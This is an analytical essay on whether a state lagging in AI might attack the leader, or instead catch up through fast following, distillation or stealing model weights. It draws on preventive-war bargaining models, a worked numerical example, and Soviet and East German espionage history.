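# Fast following, distillation and model theft as alternatives to attacking an AI leader

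## Why might a state that is behind in AI attack the leader?

A state that is behind in artificial intelligence (AI) may prefer to attack the leader while it still can if it expects AI to make the leader overwhelmingly strong. It has less to fear from waiting if it can catch up easily. It might do so through fast following (adopting methods that already work elsewhere), distillation (training its own models on the outputs of better ones) or model theft (stealing a finished model). Here, the leader is the state with the most capable AI, at present the United States, and the follower is the rival behind it, which is China in most of the literature.

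### Striking before the balance tips

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, includes any use of armed force or anything close to it, such as cyberattacks, to weaken a rival ahead of a possible conflict. His list of AI targets includes data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The means range from missile strikes to sabotage, assassination and threats. A state launches a preemptive attack, by contrast, because it thinks the other side is about to strike. A preemptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not.

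War destroys things that both sides value, so it is not obvious why two calculating governments would choose it. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* sets out the standard answer, from a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose the stronger state would win a war four times in five. The weaker one could hand over about four fifths of what they are quarrelling about, and both would avoid the destruction of fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why states sometimes fail to strike such a bargain. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, which arises when one side will later be able to break the bargain without penalty, so the other has little reason to accept it now.

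A state may attack because it expects a power shift, which is a change in what each state could win by fighting and so in what it can demand without fighting. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Before China had a bomb, attacking the programme carried a limited risk. Afterwards, any attack on China would be far more dangerous, and China could press harder in every dispute. China could have promised in 1963 never to exploit its future weapons, but nothing would have held it to that promise ten years later. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Whether an expected power shift is a good enough reason to attack depends on how much the war would harm the attacker and on how large and lasting the shift will be.

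### What a lead in AI might be worth

The largest power shift expected from AI is called decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as a state's ability to get its way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state might gain this advantage through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or very effective influence campaigns, and a small early lead might grow if AI systems help to build better ones. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most contests but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those, for example because it could find every submarine or stop every missile.

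A leader close to dominating all other states would want to reassure its rivals, if only to avoid an attack. Patell and Guest find most ways of doing so weak. Public promises are normally somewhat credible because a government that breaks its word damages its reputation, but a dominant state has much less need for a good reputation. Making sacrifices in advance to signal restraint does not help much either. An aggressive leader has even more to gain from a few quiet years than a restrained one does, so it would make the same sacrifices and wait. Governments also change, and even sincere officials cannot guarantee how the people who later hold the power will use it, or how it will change them.

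Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a follower that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the leader would abuse one, because a modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep it from attacking. They also note that a follower may expect to catch up eventually, in which case it needs to trust the leader's restraint only until then.

There are serious doubts about whether AI would give the leader a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for such an advantage. The leap in military capability would have to be very sudden, because gradual gains would give other states time to build their own systems and keep pace. AI would also have to undermine a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate.

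Fearon, in a separate chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to meet the second condition, which would require the leader either to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. A single strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the operation, so even an extremely capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender can also make the strike harder with decoys and random movement. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the leader, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its territory ahead of time. Fearon points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though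 it has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not enable the leader to conquer a nuclear-armed follower, and would give it only limited power to coerce one.

This argument seems persuasive about conquest, but it applies only to states with well-hidden nuclear forces, and it doesn't rule out smaller shifts in power. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize disputed territory, and gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Specialists also disagree on the larger question of whether sole possession of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would lead to a decisive advantage. Delaney puts the chance at more than 50 percent, while a reader who had spent time on the same problem replied with a figure below 10 percent. Both numbers are personal judgements.

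Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, at a cost that compared well with other ways of getting them. They expect that this would sometimes fail.

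### Would a follower really attack?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) predicted that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage will deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the AI powers. Their ladder of attacks begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or hackers quietly spoil its training. It then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants, missile strikes on the data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They expect that missiles would probably be unnecessary.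 They also doubt that a leader could protect itself by moving underground, since a buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build.

One escalation ladder puts model theft on the same rung as covert sabotage. But theft helps the thief catch up and, unlike sabotage, doesn't set the leader back.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes the whole scheme. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to start one. The objection about the number of targets applies mainly to the upper rungs of the ladder. A spy would need to corrupt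 only one important training run, but would still have to know which run was important.

The main reason to doubt that a state would attack is that its leaders may not believe in the danger or may not notice it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they see reasons why AI might not lead to such a war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, no government has experience of it, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Training a model also looks harmless from outside, which makes it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over it.

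Readers of Delaney's essay argue that, from abroad, even superintelligence may look like a commercial product whose military uses emerge gradually, as they did with computers. Delaney notes that satellites can show the size of a data centre, but that it is much harder for outsiders to learn which algorithms it runs.

However, the leader can't rely on disbelief for protection. Rendall and colleagues think that a government might still risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Governments can also overestimate AI. Mueller stresses that political leaders' decisions will depend more on what they expect from AI than on what it can really do, so a government might attack out of fear of a disarming strike that Fearon considers close to impossible.

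Washington's think tanks, at least, have begun to discuss intervention openly. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Wilkins (2026) covered the report under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, which goes well beyond the wording of that recommendation. Such an intervention could also come from a leader trying to keep its lead, a motive that Burdette and Demelash include in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CNAS next recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

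Mueller suggests that China's leaders might have no interest in an attack. They might follow a "fast follower" strategy, in which they let the Americans do the expensive pioneering and expect China to be better at putting the results to use. They would then give priority to espionage, and could see an attack on American laboratories as counterproductive because it would disrupt the work they planned to exploit.

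### What a follower can take without attacking

What a follower could obtain this way depends on what goes into a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The inputs are methods, data and compute. Methods are the designs and training procedures, such as how to lay out the network, what to train it on first and how to keep a long training run from failing. Data are the examples and exercises the model learns from, such as text, computer code and problems with known answers. Compute is the machinery, which CNAS (2025) describes as specialised chips in massive data centres that supply the power to train, enhance and deploy models.

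Training combines the first three ingredients. A program feeds examples to the network, measures how far the output is from the desired result, and slightly adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Those numbers are the weights, the fourth ingredient, and they are what all the spending produces. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

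A follower can obtain some of what the leader has in three ways, each with less effort than developing it alone. Algorithmic diffusion is the spread of methods through papers, staff who change employers, open models and what outsiders can infer from released products. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It gives the follower data but not the leader's weights, and the follower's model learns to reproduce part of the stronger model's ability. Theft gives the follower the weights themselves, and might also include training code and data.

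None of these routes gives a follower more compute. Methods, data and weights can be copied for almost nothing, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered. For that reason, Hendrycks and colleagues single out compute as the ingredient that governments can track and control. A follower needs chips to train a model with borrowed methods or on answers from the leader's model, and to run a stolen model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. A follower whose best model equalled the leader's could therefore still run far fewer copies of it.

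## How does the prospect of catching up weaken the case for attack?

A follower that can catch up loses less power, or loses it for a shorter time, so it has less to gain from an attack. Political scientists worked out how to weigh such a loss against the harm a war would do long before the question arose for AI.

### Why the length of a power shift matters

The standard model of preventive war comes from Fearon's 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In it, two states divide something valuable year after year, and one of them is about to become stronger. Each year the rising state chooses a division, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war decides the division in every later year, but both sides lose something by fighting. Neither state is misinformed, so war can break out only because the rising state can't bind itself to today's terms (the commitment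 problem).

To prevent an attack, the rising state has to compensate the declining one before the balance changes, but the most it can give is everything in dispute this year. If that is worth less to the declining state than what it would lose in all the years to come, the declining state fights now. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks to avoid a bad peace and need not expect a later invasion. Similarly, a state that is behind in AI could have a motive to attack if it expected to lose every dispute for decades, even if it were sure that the leader would never invade.

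Historians have often found this motive behind wars. Fearon cites A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more careful about 1914, concluding that German leaders' fear of growing Russian power made them more willing to risk war but didn't produce the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, they seem to have hoped that Russia would give way.

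Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would lose by fighting. In his model, war destroys a fraction d of the disputed prize, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to rise by D. If both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state attacks when D(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the declining state attacks to stop a shift of more than about 11 percentage points. If war destroys a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

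The shift also has to be rapid. If power shifts a little each year, the declining state loses little by delaying an attack by a year, and the rising state can make up for that loss with yearly concessions. But a sudden shift may cause a permanent loss, which the rising state has only one year's concessions to offset.

Both models assume that the shift is permanent, but a follower that expects to catch up faces a temporary one. Fearon discusses a similar case, noting that the commitment problem may weaken if states can transfer the sources of military power to each other. A rising state may even want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He sees this motive in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fast following and theft also transfer part of the source of the leader's power,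 but without the leader's consent. A leader could instead choose to share it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller counts technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that might persuade a rival not to attack.

### A condition for attack

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how much difference catching up can make. In this version, everything in dispute is worth a total of 1 each year, and the follower is currently strong enough to get a share p of it. Once the leader pulls ahead, the follower's share falls by D for T years, until it catches up and gets p again. The follower values a benefit next year at b times the same benefit now, where b is a little less than 1. If it attacks, it suffers losses of c, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute for one year.

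If the follower attacks, it pays c and keeps its share p every year, on the assumption that the attack freezes the present balance of power for good. If it waits, the leader can hand over everything this year, so the follower receives 1 instead of p. It then receives p − D for T years. Compared with attacking, waiting gains the follower 1 − p this year and saves it the cost c, but it loses D in each of the next T years. It therefore attacks if

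D(b + b² + … + bᵀ) > (1 − p) + c

The left side is the total loss from the power shift, with later years counting for less. The right side, the threshold, is the cost of the attack plus the most the leader can offer in compensation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the follower has 40 percent of the stakes (p = 0.4) and expects to lose half of that (D = 0.2). It values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's (b = 0.9), and an attack would cause it losses equal to 30 percent of one year's stakes (c = 0.3). The threshold is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If the shift is permanent, the powers of b add up to 9 and the loss from the shift is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, twice the threshold, so the follower does better by attacking. If it catches up after two years, the loss is only about 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.34, and it does better by not attacking. Attacking becomes worthwhile only if catching up would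 take more than about 6.6 years.

| How long the shift lasts | Total loss | Does attack pay if the leader concedes everything this year (threshold 0.9)? | Does attack pay if the leader concedes nothing (threshold 0.3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.18 | No | No |
| 2 years | 0.34 | No | Yes |
| 5 years | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| 10 years | 1.17 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently | 1.80 | Yes | Yes |

The result depends heavily on whether the leader is willing to compensate the follower. If the leader concedes nothing, the follower gets only its usual 0.4 this year, and the threshold falls to the cost of the attack. The break-even point drops from 6.6 years to about 1.7, so even a two-year shift barely justifies an attack. Giving the follower about 0.04 more would be enough to prevent it. With a permanent shift, the leader would have to give an extra 1.5, but it has only 0.6. In this example, catching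 up matters mainly because it reduces the necessary compensation to an amount the leader can give.

Fearon's rising state bargains harder than this leader does. It uses the follower's wish to avoid war to push each later offer down to the least the follower will accept. If the leader does the same in every later year, the follower loses a further c(1 − b) annually, the threshold falls to (1 − p) + c(1 − b), or 0.63, and the break-even point is about four years. A two-year shift still doesn't justify an attack, as long as the leader offers generous terms at the start.

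### When a temporary lead is still dangerous

The example assumes that the leader gives up its gains when the follower catches up. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might use a two-year window to take everything permanently. The follower would then lose its whole share of 0.4 in every later year, a total of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. A roughly 17 percent chance of this is enough to raise the expected loss to 0.9 and restore the motive for attack.

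That is not a high probability. Delaney gives a higher one, more than 50 percent, that sole possession of superintelligence would lead to a decisive advantage, and the reader who replied gives a lower one, below 10 percent, though neither estimate is a forecast of what a leader would do within two years. A follower with well-hidden nuclear forces has better reason to think it could survive a temporary disadvantage than one without them, which could be conquered before it caught up.

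### When catching up makes no difference

Nuclear weapons also increase the harm an attacker can expect to suffer. If the leader's retaliation would do the follower damage equal to five times the yearly stakes (c = 5), the threshold rises to 5.6. Permanently losing everything in dispute is a loss of only 3.6, so attacking is never worthwhile, and the prospect of catching up adds nothing to the follower's reasons for restraint. With the other numbers unchanged, the same is true whenever c is greater than 3.

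The case for attack depends on the expected harm to the attacker. An attack with a 10 percent chance of provoking a disaster as bad as losing 50 years of the stakes has an expected harm of 5 years of the stakes, even if it would probably go unpunished. Covert attacks may carry much less risk, so the prospect of catching up can decide whether they are worthwhile. In the example, a permanent shift justifies any attack with an expected harm below 1.2. If the shift lasts only two years and the leader concedes everything this year, even an attack with no expected harm isn't justified, because the concession is worth more than the whole loss from the shift.

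The prospect of nuclear retaliation does not necessarily rule out an attack. Patell and Guest note that a government might accept some risk of nuclear war to escape a threat to its country's survival. Survival is worth more than a share in an ordinary dispute, so the figure of 3.6 would be too low for such a government. How much the prospect of catching up weakens the case for attack therefore depends partly on whether the follower fears bad terms or losing its independence.

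### What an attack would really achieve

The condition also assumes that an attack freezes the balance of power, as victory does in Fearon's model. Most of the attacks people discuss would only delay the leader. Delaney's 2025 article *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts a campaign against American AI as successful if it causes a delay of at least six months. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) In the example, delaying a permanent shift by one year saves the follower only 0.18, which is less than the 0.3 an attack costs, so the attack isn't worthwhile even if the leader concedes nothing.

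Delaying the leader by attack is worth more if the follower uses the delay to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI, defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. An attack that stops the leader for that long removes the lead. This might take years of disruption if the follower is far behind, but a few months of well-hidden sabotage might be enough if it is close.

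A close follower has less to lose by waiting, but it would also gain more from a small attack, which complicates the argument that catching up prevents attacks. The prospect of catching up seems to weaken the case for missile strikes more clearly than the case for sabotage. Formal work on war also suggests that minor conflict can replace major conflict. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) describes a model by Schram in which the declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise, and so no longer needs to start a full war.

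Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI development while racing ahead with its own. He thinks Washington would be more willing to compromise if China combined its attacks with limits on its own program, but a follower that wants to use sabotage to overtake the leader can't offer such limits.

### Stealing the model instead

Model theft helps the follower advance rather than slowing the leader, and it differs from an attack in cost and risk of retaliation.

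| | Stealing the weights | Covert sabotage | Missile strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the follower | An intrusion or a recruited insider, and chips to run the model | Hackers, or criminals hired to damage cables and grid connections | Weapons that can reach the leader's territory, and the costs of any war that follows |
| Months of lead removed | As many as the stolen model is ahead of the follower's best, until the leader moves on | As many as the leader needs for repairs and retraining | As many as the leader needs to rebuild, probably more than after sabotage |
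| Risk of retaliation | Probably the lowest, since states already expect espionage | Higher, especially if the leader can identify the attacker | Very high |

A follower that is eight months behind can close the gap at once by stealing the leader's best model, at least in model quality. An attack would have to stop the leader's progress for the full eight months to achieve the same thing. But this gain fades, since the leader still has its researchers and chips and can build a better model. The follower must then steal again or learn enough from the stolen model to make progress itself. Damage to chips and power supplies may take longer to undo. Delaney's extreme case is high-altitude nuclear explosions, which would damage electronics across the United States. He thinks they could set AI back by years, but they are also among the attacks China is least likely to attempt.

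If the leader offers no compensation, the follower should prefer theft to attack when the cost of stealing plus the loss that remains afterward is less than the cost of an attack. In the example, an attack costs 0.3. A theft that shortens a permanent shift to one year leaves a loss of 0.18, so theft is better if it costs less than 0.12. A theft that shortens the shift only to two years leaves a loss of 0.34, which already exceeds the cost of an attack. This comparison is biased toward attack because it assumes that one attack solves the problem permanently. If an attack only delays the problem, the follower also has to count what it loses when the delay ends.

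The risk of retaliation probably matters more than any of this. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside accepted behaviour. If retaliation raises the expected loss from an attack to 5, theft is the better option at almost any realistic price. But the leader might not be able to tell whether an intruder is copying a model or preparing to corrupt it, so it could respond to theft as if it were sabotage.

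### The fast-follower argument applied to China

Delaney writes that one reason China might not attack is confidence that it can catch up. The United States may never gain a large lead if AI improves fairly slowly, or if China can keep stealing poorly protected weights even after AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. Without a large lead, the United States would have no decisive advantage for an attack to prevent. Delaney puts more weight on the capability gap, the difference between the two sides' best systems at one moment, than on who reaches superintelligence first, because the United States would not automatically dominate China by getting there a week earlier. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts with a similar view, who think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived.

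Delaney counters that China has fewer chips, so it might be unable to compete even with the same models. In the worked example, if the follower's models match the leader's after two years but it recovers only half of its lost share because it has too few chips, the total loss rises from 0.34 to 1.07. That is above the threshold of 0.9, so attacking is again the better option. The follower has to recover a little over 60 percent of its lost share for waiting to be the better option.

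A follower might also stay a few months behind forever. It would then never regain its full share, but fast following could still keep its yearly loss small. In the example, the follower can tolerate a permanent loss of up to 0.1, a quarter of its present share, if the leader compensates it fully at the start. Whether a short lag would cause a larger loss than that depends on how much military and economic use the leader can make of a few months' lead, and on how fast AI is improving.

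The argument is much weaker for states that have little hope of catching up. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Even if China follows closely behind the United States, another nuclear-armed state could have no prospect of catching up.

Delaney also estimates how likely threats and attacks are to hold back American AI. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through attacks. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

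That figure is the probability of the whole sequence, including the American retreat, not of an attack alone. The first two estimates imply a 42 percent chance that China will both fear for its position and carry out an effective campaign, which might consist entirely of cyberattacks and sabotage. The prospect of catching up affects both estimates, since a follower that stays close has less to fear and less reason to act on its fear. If it lowered each by a third, for instance, the 42 percent would fall to about 19. Delaney's percentages are personal judgements, and other specialists are less worried. In an article that RAND summarised in November 2025, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues include preventive war among six ways AI could cause a major war, but think that AI probably won't cause one.

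### What the follower believes

The follower has to decide before it knows how long the shift will last, so its decision depends on what it believes about catching up. Suppose it expects to catch up either in two years or never. With the numbers used above, attacking is the better choice if it thinks the chance of never catching up is more than about 38 percent. A government that was 70 percent confident of catching up would wait, and one that was 55 percent confident would attack, even if both had the same scientists, spies and chips.

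Hidden progress makes these judgements harder. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study power shifts that come from a state's own military investments. When rivals can see the investment, their threat of preventive war deters it, and peace holds. When they can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late to stop. Because its rivals know this, they may strike on ambiguous evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. If the same holds for AI, easy and reliable sabotage would lead to more attacks on leaders that were not about to pull away.

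Uncertainty can also make states more cautious. *Peaceful Uncertainty* notes that most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift, when they actually have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. When a model includes this uncertainty, commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the older models predict. The two findings are compatible, because a follower may hesitate when it is unsure about a long-term trend but panic when it suspects that the leader is hiding a breakthrough.

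Better information would make an attack less likely only if it were reassuring. Powell points out that in the 1930s Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it learned that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Similarly, a spy inside a leading AI company might report that the lead was small and the security poor, or that the company's models were improving in ways that nobody outside could copy. The second report would make an attack more likely, even if the spy had misunderstood the research.

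A follower can make serious mistakes by underestimating or overestimating its ability to catch up. If it underestimates that ability, it may start a war to prevent a setback that would have lasted only a year or two. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count aircraft or missiles, and the available tests are imprecise, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead and by how much.

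If the follower overestimates its ability to catch up, it will hold back from attacking for longer than its interests justify. Delaney suggests this might happen in China, where influential people seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may put its effort into other designs and be unable to follow. That error keeps the peace for a time, but it could make a later crisis harder to settle. If the follower discovered its mistake only three months before the balance changed, the leader would have three months' stakes to bargain with instead of a full year's. In the example, the threshold for attack would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the follower would prefer waiting only if it expected to catch up within about two years and nine months, instead of six and a half years.

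## Have rivals caught up by copying and espionage before?

The Soviet Union faced a similar problem after August 1945. The United States had the atomic bomb, which might have let it dictate terms. The Soviets had spies inside the American program, but they didn't know how long it would take to catch up. They responded with espionage and a crash program rather than war. East Germany later stole industrial technology for two decades and left unusually good records of it, and China has spent decades trying to copy foreign weapons. These cases are good evidence of what copying can achieve, but much weaker evidence that it prevents attacks.

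### What Soviet spies obtained, and what they couldn't

In October 1941 a British spy passed Moscow the report of the MAUD committee, a group of six physicists whom the British government had asked whether an atomic bomb was possible. The committee thought about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough, and that the work would take two or three years. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says the report had no effect at first because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, saw the report only in late 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

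Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied far more detail from about the end of 1944. He reported on the properties of plutonium, which Soviet scientists couldn't measure because they had no samples. They learned from him that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which can set off a bomb too early. He also described the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet designers were under pressure to work quickly, so they copied it for their first test in August 1949.

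This information was useful because Soviet physicists were good enough to use it. Two of them had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings. The physicists then did the research independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book.

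Spies could not supply uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 they found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. The project grew from perhaps a thousand people in early 1945 to more than 600,000 by 1951, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Another 200,000 or so worked in construction. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but even with the American design, engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

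Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program are informed guesses, but they are fairly consistent. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the first Soviet bomb, put the saving at one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). Gordon Dean, the chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same range for Fuchs alone in November 1950, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a news report archived by Papers Past. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

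The American monopoly lasted about four years, so on these estimates it would have lasted between four and a half and six without espionage. In the earlier worked example, the follower loses 0.62 from a four-year shift and 0.84 from a six-year shift. Both losses lie between the thresholds for attack, which are 0.9 if the leader concedes everything this year and 0.3 if it concedes nothing, so saving two years through espionage would not have changed the decision in either case.

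Espionage mattered less for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American design that turned out not to work. Beria's project gave this information to one team of physicists and withheld it from another, which included Andrei Sakharov. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in 1953, was based on Sakharov's idea. The Soviet Union tested a much more powerful two-stage bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. Holloway believes that Soviet scientists worked out the design themselves.

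### Why Stalin didn't attack

Stalin could not have ended the American nuclear lead by attacking. He had no atomic bombs until 1949, and his bombers couldn't reach most of the United States and return. The best of them, the Tu-4, was a copy of American B-29s that had landed in the Soviet Far East during the war. The Red Army could have invaded Western Europe, but that would not have stopped reactors in Washington State from making plutonium. The Soviet Union had also just lost 26 or 27 million people.

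Stalin also saw little need to attack. Holloway argues that he did not expect an American attack in the late 1940s, because the United States was demobilising and its people were tired of war. Stalin expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years. His more immediate worry was that Washington would use the bomb to win concessions in negotiations, so he refused to look frightened, telling a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to scare people with weak nerves. If the leader can't turn its lead into concessions, the follower loses little by waiting, even if it takes years to catch up.

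The American lead may not have been decisive while it lasted. A later study from Russia's main weapons laboratory, mentioned by Holloway, concluded that even the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, the United States could have turned the country into a radioactive desert with hydrogen bombs, but by then the Soviet Union had them too.

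Soviet behaviour is therefore consistent with the idea that a follower refrains from attacking because it can catch up, but hardly confirms it, since Stalin would probably have refrained anyway. A follower in AI has more options for attack than he did, from sabotage to missile strikes.

The Soviet case also shows how late a follower may react. According to the Carnegie summary, Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even when the first American test was imminent. Stalin made the bomb his country's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. A government that ignores good intelligence until it sees a dramatic demonstration loses years it could have spent catching up.

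### The American debate on preventive war

The United States could have struck first. It expected its atomic monopoly to end, and some prominent people wanted to act before it did. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

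The most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War. In August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, proposed in a speech that Americans become "aggressors for peace". A few days later a newspaper quoted Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, as saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech and the Air Force suspended Anderson. President Truman then said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

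The military case against the idea was strong. The United States had only 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a secret policy paper that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, raised the same military problem and added that many Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant.

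The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the atomic spies may have wanted to create a balance quickly, partly to keep the West from starting a preventive war. It adds that the West turned out not to be inclined to start one. The Soviet Union caught up safely mainly because an American attack looked both wrong and likely to bring heavy losses. Still, American debate about preventive war was loudest when the Soviet arsenal existed but was small. A follower catching up in AI could similarly alarm the leader just as the follower's own reasons to attack are weakening.

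### What theft did for East Germany

The Soviet bomb was a single project, so it's hard to separate the effect of spying from everything else. East Germany provides better data. The foreign intelligence service of its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West. The index survived the end of the regime by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to measure what the spying was worth, and an earlier version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) gives more detail.

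The index lists 189,725 items from nearly 3,000 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators had labelled each item with keywords, such as "optics" or "IBM", and the economists used these to assign the items to 16 industries. They then compared how much information each industry received, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the following three years. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces with a given amount of labour and capital. They allowed for the initial gap, each side's patent applications (a rough measure of its own research) and lasting differences between industries.

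In the 2017 version, an industry that received one standard deviation more information narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by about 7 percentage points. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) reports 7.3 points for the published version.

This could be misleading if the Stasi had sent its spies into industries that were about to improve anyway. To check, the economists looked only at the information they would have expected from informants already in place in 1970. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, often probably because they had retired or changed jobs. Both checks produced larger effects than the basic comparison. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other countries, as expected, since those countries never received it. It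 therefore seems quite likely that the spying raised East German productivity.

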